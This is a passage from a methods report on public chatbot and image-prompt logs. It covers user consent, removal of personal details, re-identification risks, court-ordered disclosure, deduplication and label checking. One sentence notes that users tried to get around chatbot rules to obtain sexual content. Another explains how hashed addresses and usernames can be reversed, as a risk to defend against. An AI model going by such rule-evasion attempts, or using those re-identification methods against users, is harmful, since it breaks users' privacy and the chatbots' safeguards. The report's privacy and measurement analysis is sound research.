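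When users upload pictures, the text of their prompts is a less complete record of what they asked for. Tucker-Ray and colleagues give the example of a user who uploads a photo of a dog and one of a world leader and writes "make this look like this". Nobody could classify that request from the words alone. A log that included the pictures would be more informative, but it would also expose users' families and homes.

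Outside researchers have turned to social media instead. Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, collected more than 31,000 prompts from posts on X about the image generator in GPT-4o. They searched for posts and followed the replies, where users often put the prompt. They then used AI models to extract the text and read screenshots. The collection includes requests to translate a product label and to make a receipt with a given total. The prompts read more like normal sentences than older keyword lists do, probably in large part because newer models understand sentences better, but people on X also write for human readers.

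Like a shared-link log, such a collection includes only what people wanted to show. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that users post successes more often than failures, and that requests for the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli are unusually common because of a trend. Some of the text came from a model rather than from users. When someone posted a template with blanks, the model guessed the missing words from pictures other people had made with the template.

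Researchers still use the Discord prompts because there is no large public log from these chat products. The image-detection study *Fleet* (2026) describes 5,000 prompts from DiffusionDB as "authentic user input". Real users did write them, but in August 2022 and for a model that read only the first 75 tokens.

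## Handling personal information and consent

WildChat's users had to consent twice before they could type anything, while DiffusionDB's users got no notice. Users' consent does not cover the relatives, colleagues and ex-partners they mention to chatbots, and deleting names protects those people less than it seems to.

### What users agreed to

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the two agreements. The first screen told users what data the service would collect, that it might be used for research or product development, and that third parties might receive it. A pop-up then asked them to confirm that their data "may be published or shared". Anyone who declined could not use the chatbot. The paper describes no way to withdraw a conversation later. Offering one would be hard because a service without accounts can't easily tell which records belong to the person asking.

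Visitors to the LMSYS site accepted terms of use that allowed the release of their conversations. This also counts as permission, but people often accept terms without reading them, so WildChat's pop-up is better evidence that users knew their conversations could be published.

For DiffusionDB, Wang and colleagues infer consent from the server's public-domain terms, but permission to reuse a picture isn't obviously permission to gather a month of someone's prompts under one scrambled username. The project had no ethics review and no analysis of how the dataset might affect the users. Wang and colleagues argue that the risk is minimal because the data were already public. This is partly right, but an old message in a chat channel is much harder to find than a row in a searchable table. People can use an online form to ask to have their images removed, but only if they have heard of the dataset,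 and removal doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded.

Shared links are harder to judge because users published them, but often for a particular reader. Someone who sends a friend a link to a funny conversation has not agreed to its use in a research dataset. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) objects to ShareGPT for this reason and prefers WildChat, although it uses both.

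InVivoGPT, the collection of donated ChatGPT histories, has the most careful consent process of these datasets. An ethics board approved the study, and participants learned of the risks before giving explicit consent. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports personal data in 35% of the conversations, and information about family or friends in 12.8% of the turns. GPT-4o assigned these labels and was right about personal data in 79% of a hand-checked sample, so the figures are approximate. The donors could not consent on behalf of the family and friends they discussed.

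### How programs remove personal details

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that can identify a person, such as a name, email address or phone number. Zhao and colleagues removed PII in ten languages from WildChat, using Microsoft's Presidio tool, the language-analysis program spaCy and some rules of their own.

First, pattern rules find text with a fixed format. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain, and a credit card number has a set length and a last digit calculated from the others. Next, a model trained to recognize names marks words that refer to people, places or organizations. It uses the surrounding sentence, so it can often distinguish the person in "Rose called me" from the flower in "I planted a rose". Finally, the program deletes each item or replaces it with a label.

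Suppose a nurse writes, "I'm Maeve Collins, maeve@example.com. I'm the only night nurse at the Ardmore hospice and my manager Declan has started drinking again. Help me write to HR." A program that removes people's names and email addresses might turn this into "I'm NAME, EMAIL. I'm the only night nurse at the Ardmore hospice and my manager NAME has started drinking again. Help me write to HR." Anyone who works at the hospice could still tell who wrote the message, and would also learn about the drinking of her manager, who never used the chatbot.

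Removing "Ardmore" as well would help, but not against a reader who already suspects which hospice it is. To protect both people, an editor would have to work out which facts are rare and who might recognize them. No pattern rule can do this, because "the only night nurse" contains only ordinary words.

The programs also miss plain identifiers. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that Presidio often overlooks details with unusual formatting, and prompts often contain typos, pasted code and half-finished forms. Even a small error rate leaves many identifiers in a large log. If 50,000 conversations each contain one email address and the program catches 98% of the addresses, 1,000 remain.

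Removing too much information damages research. Replacing every name in a story with the same label makes it hard to tell who is speaking to whom, and it hides whether the story is about Harry Potter or a wizard the user made up. Numbered labels keep the characters distinct, but when the text describes a real quarrel, they also preserve who did what to whom, which can be a privacy risk.

Zheng and colleagues dropped whole conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M when they found personally identifiable information in them. This leaves the remaining text intact, but it probably makes tasks that involve many personal details, such as writing letters and CVs, look rarer than they were.

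### What *Trust No Bot* found

Mireshghallah and colleagues measured the personal information left in WildChat after the removal. Their main sample has 5,000 English conversations, one from each hashed IP address. They excluded very short conversations and any that began with the same 20 characters as another. For comparison, they drew 1,000 WildChat conversations without the address and duplicate filters, and 1,000 from ShareGPT.

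The researchers looked for personally identifiable information with Microsoft Azure's commercial detector, which covers more than 20 categories, and checked its results by hand. They dropped categories with many errors, such as passport numbers, although one flagged passport number was real. The detector also labelled some strings as international bank account numbers. None of them were, but most were access tokens for online services, which work like passwords, so the researchers kept that category.

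The detector can't tell that a conversation is about drug use or a failing marriage, so the researchers made two lists of categories and had GPT-4 apply them. The first has 21 tasks, such as translation, code editing and personal advice. They developed it by reading 300 conversations, ten from each of 30 topics that a program had found in the log. The second covers sensitive topics:

- academic and educational information
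- quoted code
- fandom, meaning stories and discussion about particular shows or books
- hobbies and habits
- financial and corporate information
- sexual and erotic content
- healthcare
- job, visa and other applications
- personal relationships
- emotions and mental health
- politics and religion

The researchers checked 20 conversations for each label that GPT-4 had assigned and discarded labels that were right less than 70% of the time. This removed three task labels and one of the twelve topic labels, quoted emails and messages. The remaining topic labels were right 87% of the time on average. The researchers checked each label only in conversations where GPT-4 had applied it, so this figure doesn't measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed.

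More than 70% of the queries contained detected personally identifiable information (PII), and almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic that PII detection doesn't cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Hobbies and habits came up in 8.7% of the conversations, healthcare in 4.1%, and politics and religion in 0.7%. By task, the detector found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. The researchers call these two contexts unexpected, but personal details can easily get in when someone pastes a whole letter to be translated or a code file with the author's name and email at the top.

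The 70% figure sounds worse than it is because it includes names of organizations and people, and many of the people are characters in stories. The detector also mistook code such as "object.id" for web addresses. The 48% rate for translation is below the overall rate, so it is surprising only if one expected translation to contain hardly any personal details. Email and street addresses were among the rarest categories, but those labels were nearly always correct, and many of the details belonged to real people.

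The sensitive topics are harder to dismiss because they remain after PII is removed. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that users pasted private messages, often about work or money, into requests for help with a reply. Sexual content appeared mostly in stories, role-play and attempts to get around the model's rules. An erotic story with no real names could still embarrass its author if someone traced it to them. The shares come from a sample with one conversation per address, so they are weak evidence of how much of this material the full log contains.

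### Linking one person's conversations

The risk grows when someone can connect several conversations. WildChat's records make this possible, partly because the request headers show the browser's version and preferred languages. Here are three invented records from the same region:

| Time | Hashed address | Browser and languages | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 08:05 | a41e | Firefox on Linux; Irish, Polish | Improve a reference for a pupil at a named village school |
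| 3 March, 23:40 | a41e | Firefox on Linux; Irish, Polish | Explain the side effects of an antidepressant |
| 4 March, 23:52 | 77c0 | Firefox on Linux; Irish, Polish | Write to a sister about leaving a husband |

The first two records share an address. The third has a different one, perhaps because the user was staying somewhere else, but the unusual combination of browser and languages and the late hour suggest the same person. None of the records contains a name, but the school probably has only one teacher who speaks Polish, and the first record connects that teacher to the other two records. The link could also be wrong, for example if a husband and wife share a computer, and then the reader would attribute one person's medication to the other.

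Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could link a user's conversations in this way, and that browser details rarely change because they belong to the device. They still write that hashing and state-level locations make it infeasible to trace a conversation to an individual. That may be true for someone who has only the address, but it doesn't account for what people write about themselves.

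Hashed identifiers can sometimes be recovered by guessing. The older and still common type of IP address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone who knows the hashing method can hash all of them and look for a match, unless the publisher mixed in a secret value first. Usernames are even easier to test. Wang and colleagues name the standard method they used to hash Discord usernames, so if they added no secret value, anyone could hash a username they know and look up that person's prompts.

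A publisher can reduce these risks by replacing the hash with a random number for each user, rounding times to the day and leaving out browser details. Researchers can still use the random numbers to count users and correct for heavy users. This prevents attacks on the hash, but the numbers still link each person's conversations, so someone could recognize a person from the text.

### Chats that reached search engines and courts

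In the summer of 2025, many people found out that conversations they thought were private were on Google. Search engines could discover a shared ChatGPT conversation only if the user ticked an option allowing it. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that more than 4,500 such conversations appeared on Google, some with highly personal details. OpenAI at first considered the option's label clear enough, but *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) explains that some people may have ticked it to send the conversation to friends. OpenAI soon withdrew the option and said it was working to remove the pages from search results.

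Grok's share button created a public page that search engines could read, without warning users. Search engines indexed more than 370,000 conversations. Nolan reports that these included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Journalists at Forbes traced shared conversations back to two users and contacted them. Neither had known that their conversations were public. The reports mention no special technique for identifying them.

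ShareChat found its Grok conversations through the Internet Archive. Some of the users probably never meant to publish anything. Removing a page from Google doesn't remove the archived copy, so a conversation's presence in the log doesn't prove that the user wanted strangers to read it.

Courts can also demand conversations that companies have promised to keep private or delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles and want to see how often ChatGPT reproduces them. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Must Turn Over ChatGPT Logs in New York Times Case*. The publishers asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

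OpenAI then resisted handing over the full sample, citing privacy, but Wang ordered it to do so in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already applied to the evidence. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, and in March Wang added 88 million output logs, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

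The publishers allege that the sample OpenAI delivered was too heavily redacted to use, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian news report. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and have asked the court to punish it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. As of early November 2026, the court had not ruled on the main copyright question, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

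The 20 million conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample would be very useful to researchers who study ordinary ChatGPT use, but it is court evidence, not a public log. A research group that stores raw conversations could face a similar demand, so it has good reason to delete original network addresses and unredacted text once it no longer needs them.

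### Releasing something other than the text

Publishers who want to protect users have several alternatives to an open download. Each makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

The mildest restriction is gated access, where researchers apply, say what they intend to do and accept conditions, as they must for the full version of WildChat-4.8M. A stricter version lets them work with the records only on the owner's computers. Approved researchers can still read the conversations and find mistakes in the labels, but anyone who wants to repeat their work needs separate approval, and the owner can turn down a critic.

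Companies usually prefer aggregate reporting. Anthropic's Clio produces its statistics in several steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details. The nurse's request might become "write a complaint about a manager".
2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
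3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details. The nurse's group might be "draft workplace complaints".
4. Clio discards groups that come from too few conversations or users, so that a group can't describe one person.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still reveal too much.
6. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, which the company's analysts can browse.

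Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. This is useful evidence that the grouping works, but outsiders can't read the real conversations to check whether a label such as "workplace complaints" fits. A mistake in the first summary carries through every later step. The size limit also removes rare uses, including some serious kinds of misuse. Outsiders can try a similar method on a public log, but that doesn't check the results for Claude's users.

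Aggregate counts can still reveal what an individual did. Suppose a company reports that 41 users did something one week and 42 did it the next. An observer who knows that the only change was one person joining learns that the new person did it. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to the results. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where the publisher chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

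For a count in which each person appears at most once, the publisher can add noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the count is typically off by about two, which makes no difference to a count of 40,000 but makes a count of three almost meaningless. Each new statistic about the same people also weakens the privacy guarantee unless the publisher adds more noise. Outsiders who know the size of the noise can calculate the error it causes, but they can't calculate the error from a classifier that put conversations in the wrong category. The publisher also has to limit how much each person contributes, so the statistics may hide the heavy users who account for much of a log.

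A synthetic log consists of invented conversations that resemble real ones. A developer trains a model on real conversations and has it write new ones, which anyone can then download. Synthetic logs are convenient for testing software, but Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that models can memorize and repeat their training text, so a nurse in a synthetic log might be a real person. Training with differential privacy limits this risk by restricting each record's influence on the model and adding noise, but rare requests then tend to be missing from the synthetic log. A researcher who finds a strange pattern in a synthetic log needs the real log to tell whether users or the model produced it.

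Gated access is therefore the best of these options for checking a disputed result, and aggregate statistics are safer for routine reporting. A company could offer both by publishing the statistics and letting a few independent researchers inspect a sample of the underlying conversations.

### Before using or quoting a record

Researchers should first read what users agreed to when the log was collected, because the licence alone doesn't show this. They should also download the current version, since older copies may contain records that people have asked to remove. Researchers who plan to link conversations or follow individuals should consult an ethics board.

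Researchers should ask who will see their records before sending them to an outside service for labelling. InVivoGPT used GPT-4o partly because OpenAI already had the donors' conversations, and chose a type of account whose data OpenAI doesn't use for training. That reasoning wouldn't justify sending the conversations to another company.

Researchers need to take more care when quoting conversations than when reporting counts. Mireshghallah and colleagues changed names and other details in the examples they printed, but anyone with the log can search for the unchanged words, find the original record and look up everything else from the same hashed address. For a sensitive conversation, a paraphrase or an invented example is safer, and the researcher can test it by searching the log for its most unusual phrase. The researcher should also reread the record and consider, for each person it mentions,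 whether a colleague or relative could recognize them.

Anyone who finds a password, an access token or a real person's address in a log should leave it out of notes and publications, never try the password or token, and tell the log's maintainers. Mireshghallah and colleagues did this with the sensitive examples they found in WildChat before publishing their paper.

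## Cleaning and classifying the records

Researchers have to clean a log before counting anything in it. The usual order is to remove duplicates and templated traffic, choose what to count, draw a sample, label it, check the labels and work out how uncertain the result is. The order matters. For example, someone who draws 1,000 records from WildChat-4.8M before cleaning it will get about 390 requests that share a template with at least 99 others.

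### Duplicates and templated traffic

Exact duplicates are easy to remove, because a program can compare the texts and keep the first copy. Templated prompts are harder to remove, because each one is slightly different. Recipe software might send the same long instructions thousands of times with a new list of ingredients at the end.

Zheng and colleagues found 20 topic groups in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two of which contain many such prompts. They left removing these prompts to future work, so anyone who uses the log has to do it.

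Hicke and Tomlinson classified conversations in WildChat-4.8M as templated when at least 100 of them began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, whose conversations made up 39% of the public version. The most common, with 200,698 conversations, instructs the model to play a chatty character named Zexy in a group on Blockman Go, a gaming platform. Others instruct it to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney (145,547), check whether a text is a job advertisement (24,949) or translate recipes into French (15,589). Leaving these conversations in would make recruitment and cooking look far more popular than they were.

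Nine of the ten largest templates arrived in bursts after September 2024. Removing the templates shrank the bursts by more than half, but the numbers of conversations and addresses stayed abnormally high, presumably because some scripts didn't fit the definition of a template. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore used only conversations from before September 2024 in their main analysis. This cutoff discards eleven months of genuine conversations, including many with newer models, and keeps the Midjourney template, the one exception among the ten. When they reran the analysis without templated conversations, the trends hardly changed.

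The bursts could explain an odd result in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, which uses WildChat-4.8M up to July 2025 and does not mention removing templates. Self-expression, a category that includes greetings and role play, rises from under 10% of conversations in most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025. A script that plays a chatty character would probably be placed in this category, and the conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat average only 1.05 turns, which looks more like a program than a person chatting. The paper suggests instead that people were broadening their use of ChatGPT. Recounting without the templates would help to show which explanation is right.

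Other researchers have used different rules on WildChat:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) groups prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group.
- *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) counts sequences of seven words in opening prompts. Its researchers read the most frequent ones, found one template in as many as 81,196 conversations, and had 384,336 conversations left after removing near-duplicates.
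- *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) uses MinHash, which gives each text a short fingerprint so that texts with many word sequences in common tend to match. This avoids comparing every pair of texts, which in a log of a million would take about 500 billion comparisons. It cut the log from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000.

A strict rule for removing duplicates also removes real requests. Mireshghallah and colleagues dropped conversations that shared their first 20 characters with another. "Write an email to my" is exactly 20 characters long, so "Write an email to my landlord" and "Write an email to my sister" would count as duplicates. This did little harm in a study of personal disclosures, but it would make emails look rarer in a study of what people ask AI to do. Keeping a few examples from each group, as *Would this change your answer?* does, is a reasonable compromise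 when nobody can tell whether a template came from a script or from people who copied a popular prompt.

The hashed address can help separate the two. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat for requests that assume the chatbot can do something it can't, such as open a web link. They removed near-duplicates only if the conversations came from the same address and their first substantial messages shared at least 80% of their distinct words. Of the 47 conversations they removed, 18 came from people who had retried a request that needed internet access, so the final counts understate how persistent that mistake was.

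O'Brien and colleagues also excluded 126 of the 953 conversations they reviewed because of their language, although WildChat tags all of them as English. Some people switch languages partway through a conversation, which a single tag can't record.

### What to count

A study can count turns, conversations or users. Chatterji and colleagues classified single ChatGPT messages but let the classifying model read the ten messages before each one. A co-author explains on the blog forklightning that some people keep using one conversation for many topics, so a single label for all of it would mean little, while a single message often lacks context.

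Another study titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also labelled single messages, then gave each conversation the label that most of its messages had. If someone describes a painful breakup in three messages and asks for advice in a fourth, the conversation counts as "expressing" and the request for advice is not counted. This seems to happen often. One of the researchers read 100 "expressing" conversations from each country, and nearly all contained a request for information, advice or some other help.

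Counting users instead of conversations can change which task ranks first. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that writing stories was the most frequent task in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but explanation came first in their main sample, which included one conversation per hashed address. They attribute the difference to a few power users. The main sample also excluded conversations with duplicate openings, which may explain part of the difference, but Gupta and colleagues also found that fiction's share fell when they counted each user once.

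An invented log of 50 conversations shows how the reversal comes about:

| Users | Conversations each | Task | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heavy user | 32 | Stories | 64% | 10% |
| Two light users | 2 | Stories | 8% | 20% |
| Seven light users | 2 | Explanations | 28% | 70% |

Stories make up 72% of the conversations, but only 30% of the users asked for one. The share of conversations is useful for describing the service's workload, but a claim about what "most people" do has to be based on the share of users.

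The simpler way to count users equally is to keep one random conversation from each. The other is to keep every conversation and weight each one by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of conversations its user had. If a user had 32 conversations, each counts as 1/32. Weighting uses all the data, so it usually gives a steadier estimate, but someone has to label every conversation.

Both methods rely on the address to identify a user. Hicke and Tomlinson reduce the error from shared addresses with a filter, whose limit they set at 161 conversations because that was the largest number that at least ten addresses had. The filter can't distinguish a university network from one very active person, so it probably removes some of the heaviest individual users too. It also misses scripts whose requests arrive from many addresses. The late bursts in WildChat-4.8M raised the number of addresses as well as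 conversations, so counting each address once would not have removed them.

### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample is enough to measure common uses. With 1,000 conversations from different users, the margin of error for a use with a 20% share is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Rare uses need another approach because a random sample contains few examples of them. In their early work, O'Brien and colleagues read 500 random conversations about Python programming and flagged only 50 as showing a misconception.

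They then had a language model search all 11,429 such conversations and flag even doubtful cases, and they read what it found. The best model they tried would have cost about $2,000, so they used a free one for the first pass and a stronger one to recheck its finds. The free model recovered all 12 test examples in each of ten runs, but its other finds varied from run to run. This method is good for collecting examples, but it can't show how common the misconceptions are, because nobody knows how many the first pass missed.

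Researchers can also deliberately sample some groups more heavily. Hicke and Tomlinson wanted enough heavy users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot to study, so they drew about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 with 50 or more. Few people use a chatbot on 50 days, so an average over this sample would not represent any real population. Researchers must reweight the sample to get an overall figure.

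### Clusters or fixed categories

Clustering derives groups from the data. Zheng and colleagues took the prompts from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped those shorter than 32 or longer than 1,536 characters. They used a model to turn each remaining prompt into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers like those Clio uses to group its summaries. They then grouped the prompts with k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres, here 20. It assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its prompts, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. They used GPT-4 to summarize the topic of the 100 prompts nearest to each centre.

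Clustering can find uses that nobody thought to look for, including scripts. But the researcher chooses the number of groups, and k-means will produce 20 whether the data contain eight topics or 200. Five of the 20 groups in LMSYS-Chat-1M concern coding and software, so comparing the sizes of single groups would understate coding. The summaries describe only the middle of each group, and a prompt near the edge may have little to do with the group's title. The length limits exclude both "hi" and most pasted documents.

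With a fixed taxonomy, the researcher writes the categories first and a language model assigns each record to one. Hicke and Tomlinson gave GPT-4o-mini nine intents, such as summarization and looking up information, and about thirty subject areas, each with a definition. The model had to write a one-sentence explanation of its choice before giving the label. Because the categories stay the same, researchers can compare different months or logs, which is very hard to do with clusters from separate runs.

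A taxonomy's weaknesses are mostly in its definitions. Hicke and Tomlinson's category "professional writing and editing" covers texts for academic purposes, such as essays and theses, though its name suggests business emails. It holds about 1% of conversations among WildChat's less active users, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that hardly any of them wanted help with writing for work. It's also unclear whether the tenant's email about the boiler belongs under home repairs or law, and the model has to pick one.

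Studies also define the same label differently. Chatterji and colleagues classified any message that asked for neither information nor a task as "expressing". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella limited the label to messages that shared emotions, statements or reflections, and put the rest under "other". The two studies' shares for "expressing" therefore aren't strictly comparable.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified the same conversations with both a fixed taxonomy and clustering. OpenAI's 24 categories let them compare their results with ChatGPT's users worldwide. Clustering each country separately revealed religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and requests for advice on earning money online in India and Pakistan. Neither subject has its own category among the 24. Comparing these clusters across countries is risky, because a subject may form one cluster in one country and three in another.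 Researchers could avoid this problem by using clusters to find missing categories, adding those to a taxonomy and then labelling every conversation again.

### Checking labels with Cohen's kappa

A model's labels need checking against human ones, and the simplest measure is how often the two agree. But agreement can be high by chance. If two people each label 90% of conversations "not coding" at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

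κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called moderate, and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

Hicke and Tomlinson published enough detail for a full calculation. Each of them judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, and both labelled the same 254 English conversations from WildChat:

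| First annotator | Second: not completed | Second: partially | Second: completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not completed | 15 | 7 | 51 | 73 |
| Partially | 1 | 12 | 30 | 43 |
| Completed | 1 | 7 | 130 | 138 |
| Total | 17 | 26 | 211 | 254 |

The two annotators agreed on 15 + 12 + 130 = 157 conversations, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 157/254, or 0.618. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is the product of the two annotators' shares for each label, summed over the labels. The first annotator chose "completed" for 138 of the 254 conversations and the second for 211, which gives 0.543 × 0.831 = 0.451. "Not completed" adds 0.019 and "partially" 0.017, so *p*ₑ is 0.488. Kappa is then (0.618 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488), or 0.25, which is low.

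More than half of the disagreements are 51 conversations that the first annotator marked as not completed and the second marked as completed. Most had no real task, because the user wrote something like "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help. Both labels are defensible, so a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem, and the categories need a "no task" option.

The model's labels did no better, with a kappa of 0.29 against the first annotator and 0.12 against the second. The model had marked 98 conversations in the second comparison as not completed, but the annotator thought 77 of them were completed. The sample contained equal numbers of each model label, although "completed" is by far the most common in the full log. After reweighting for this, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that they would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of conversations. But a program that answered "completed"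 every time might also reach high agreement on such a log.

These labels are therefore weak evidence of success. If one group of users has a higher completion rate than another, its members may have made more concrete requests and said "Hi" less often. Hicke and Tomlinson accept this and treat completion as a rough sign of how concrete the task was. Even a reliable label would show only that the chatbot appeared to do what the user asked, not that the answer was correct or useful.

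The labels for intent and subject area have better support. Hicke and Tomlinson based their prompts for these labels on an earlier study in which GPT-4's labels agreed with a human consensus at a kappa of 0.57 for intent and 0.70 for subject. They used the smaller GPT-4o-mini and did not repeat the check, so those figures may not apply exactly to their labels. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* likewise relies on OpenAI's earlier validation for most of its labels. That validation used only 149 WildChat conversations, and the human annotators often disagreed with each other.

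It is better to check a classifier on records that were not used to improve it. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), two researchers labelled one set of conversations and used it to improve the classifier. They then labelled a second set without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier agreed with the human consensus nearly equally on both sets (a kappa of 0.743), which is good evidence that the researchers had not merely tuned it to the first set.

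Low agreement can also be a reason to change the categories. O'Brien and colleagues began with 11 kinds of misconception and a kappa of 0.52. Some kinds were impossible to judge from the text. For example, asking whether a program "works" doesn't show that a user thinks the chatbot can run it. They kept eight clearer kinds and reached 0.62 on a new set of 30 conversations, then 0.72 after discussing their disagreements and tightening one definition. Because the discussion partly accounts for the increase to 0.72, 0.62 is the better guide to how well annotators who hadn't conferred would agree.

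Three of the researchers later reviewed labels that a colleague had assigned, and agreed with them at 0.91 to 0.97. O'Brien and colleagues warn against treating this as independent agreement, because the reviewers could see the labels.

Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure on a rare category. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models on 240 decisions, and a majority of the human annotators had applied a label in only 23 of them. One model was right in 95% of the decisions, but it missed 11 of those 23 labels and wrongly added one. Researchers should therefore report how many real cases the classifier missed in each category and how many of its labels were wrong.

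### Reporting uncertainty

The usual margin of error assumes that every conversation is independent, but conversations from one user tend to be alike. In the invented log above, stories have a share of 72%, and the usual formula gives a margin of plus or minus 12 points. That margin is far too narrow, because one person wrote 32 of the 36 story requests.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a bootstrap that resamples users. The program draws users at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, and includes all their conversations. It calculates the share in that new sample, repeats the whole process 5,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the invented log, about 35% of the new samples would miss the heavy user, and stories would average about 22% in those samples. In the others, their share would usually exceed 70%. The resulting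 range would be too wide to treat the 72% as a reliable estimate for people in general.

The method also matters with real data. In the Indian sample, 26% of women's conversations were about coursework, compared with 18% of men's. The gap was larger in Pakistan, 33% to 21%, but the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. The Pakistani sample had only 50 women, so a few who had many conversations about coursework could have produced the gap.

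Comparing many categories creates another problem, because at the 95% level about one comparison in 20 will look like a real difference by chance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella corrected for the number of comparisons. Several differences between men and women in OpenAI's topic categories looked real before the correction, but none did afterward.

None of these ranges account for the classifier's mistakes. If the true share of a use is *p*, and the classifier catches a fraction *s* of the real cases and wrongly labels a fraction *f* of the rest, the measured share will be *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Suppose that 10% of conversations are about cooking, and the classifier catches 80% of them but also labels 5% of the others as cooking. The measured share will be 12.5%, and labelling more conversations won't correct the error. A researcher who knows *s* and *f* can solve for *p*, but estimating *s* requires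 reading conversations that the classifier didn't label as cooking as well as those it did.

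## What people ask for, according to the public logs

Coding is the most prominent subject in LMSYS-Chat-1M, writing in WildChat, and looking up information in ShareChat. These logs come from different groups of people, but the researchers also categorized the requests differently, which alone can change the results a great deal.

### Topics in the three logs

Zheng and colleagues found 20 groups of prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Five are about coding and software, and three contain unsafe requests. Most of the others cover general knowledge, business questions and help with writing. The researchers included follow-up prompts, so a programmer who followed up with six error messages counts for more than someone who asked one question about history.

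Zhao and colleagues classified the opening turns of 1,000 English WildChat conversations, using a small model trained to imitate GPT-4's labels. "Assisting or creative writing" made up 61.9%, followed by analysis and explanations of decisions (13.6%), coding (6.7%), factual information (6.3%) and mathematical reasoning (6.1%). The margin of error is about three percentage points for writing and 1.5 for coding, so writing clearly comes first, but the sample is too small to rank the last three.

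*ShareChat* uses OpenAI's 24 categories, grouped under seven headings, and labels each message instead of each conversation. The classifier matched the human labels for 82 of 100 English messages. "Seeking information" averages 39.6% of messages across the five chatbots, "other or unknown" 19.0% and "technical help" 12.4%. These averages seem to give each chatbot equal weight, although ChatGPT supplied 82% of the turns and Claude less than 1%. Weighted by turns, "seeking information" averages about 36%.

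The chatbots differ most in how often people use them to look things up, which accounts for 63.3% of messages to Perplexity, 42.8% to Grok, 38.3% to Gemini and 34.2% to ChatGPT. Technical help makes up a larger share of messages to Claude (17.0%) than to the other chatbots, but the classifier put a quarter of Claude's messages under "other or unknown". Writing accounts for only 10.6% of messages to ChatGPT. People who get help with a cover letter have little reason to publish the conversation, so a log of shared links probably understates how often people use chatbots for writing.

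*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* sorts its WildChat conversations under the same seven headings. Writing is the largest category here, at 33.2%, followed by information seeking (20.2%), self-expression (16.7%), practical guidance (14.7%) and technical help (9.0%). Translation is the most common of the 24 narrower categories, at 9.1%. The study classes 61.1% of the conversations as related to work, compared with 40.9% in a British sample and 83.8% in a Chinese one, both also from WildChat.

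These conversations are weak evidence about Australians. Persian accounts for 11.3% of them and Yoruba for 3.1%, which looks high for Australia. This might reflect a few heavy users, or people elsewhere whose connections ran through Australian servers. Only 1,288 conversations, or 3.4%, refer to anything Australian. Those are more useful because they show what a test of local knowledge could include, such as consumer law, university entrance scores and disputes over car warranties.

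### How much of WildChat is fiction?

Researchers have published very different answers to this question, all of them from WildChat:

| Study | What it counted | Which conversations | Share |
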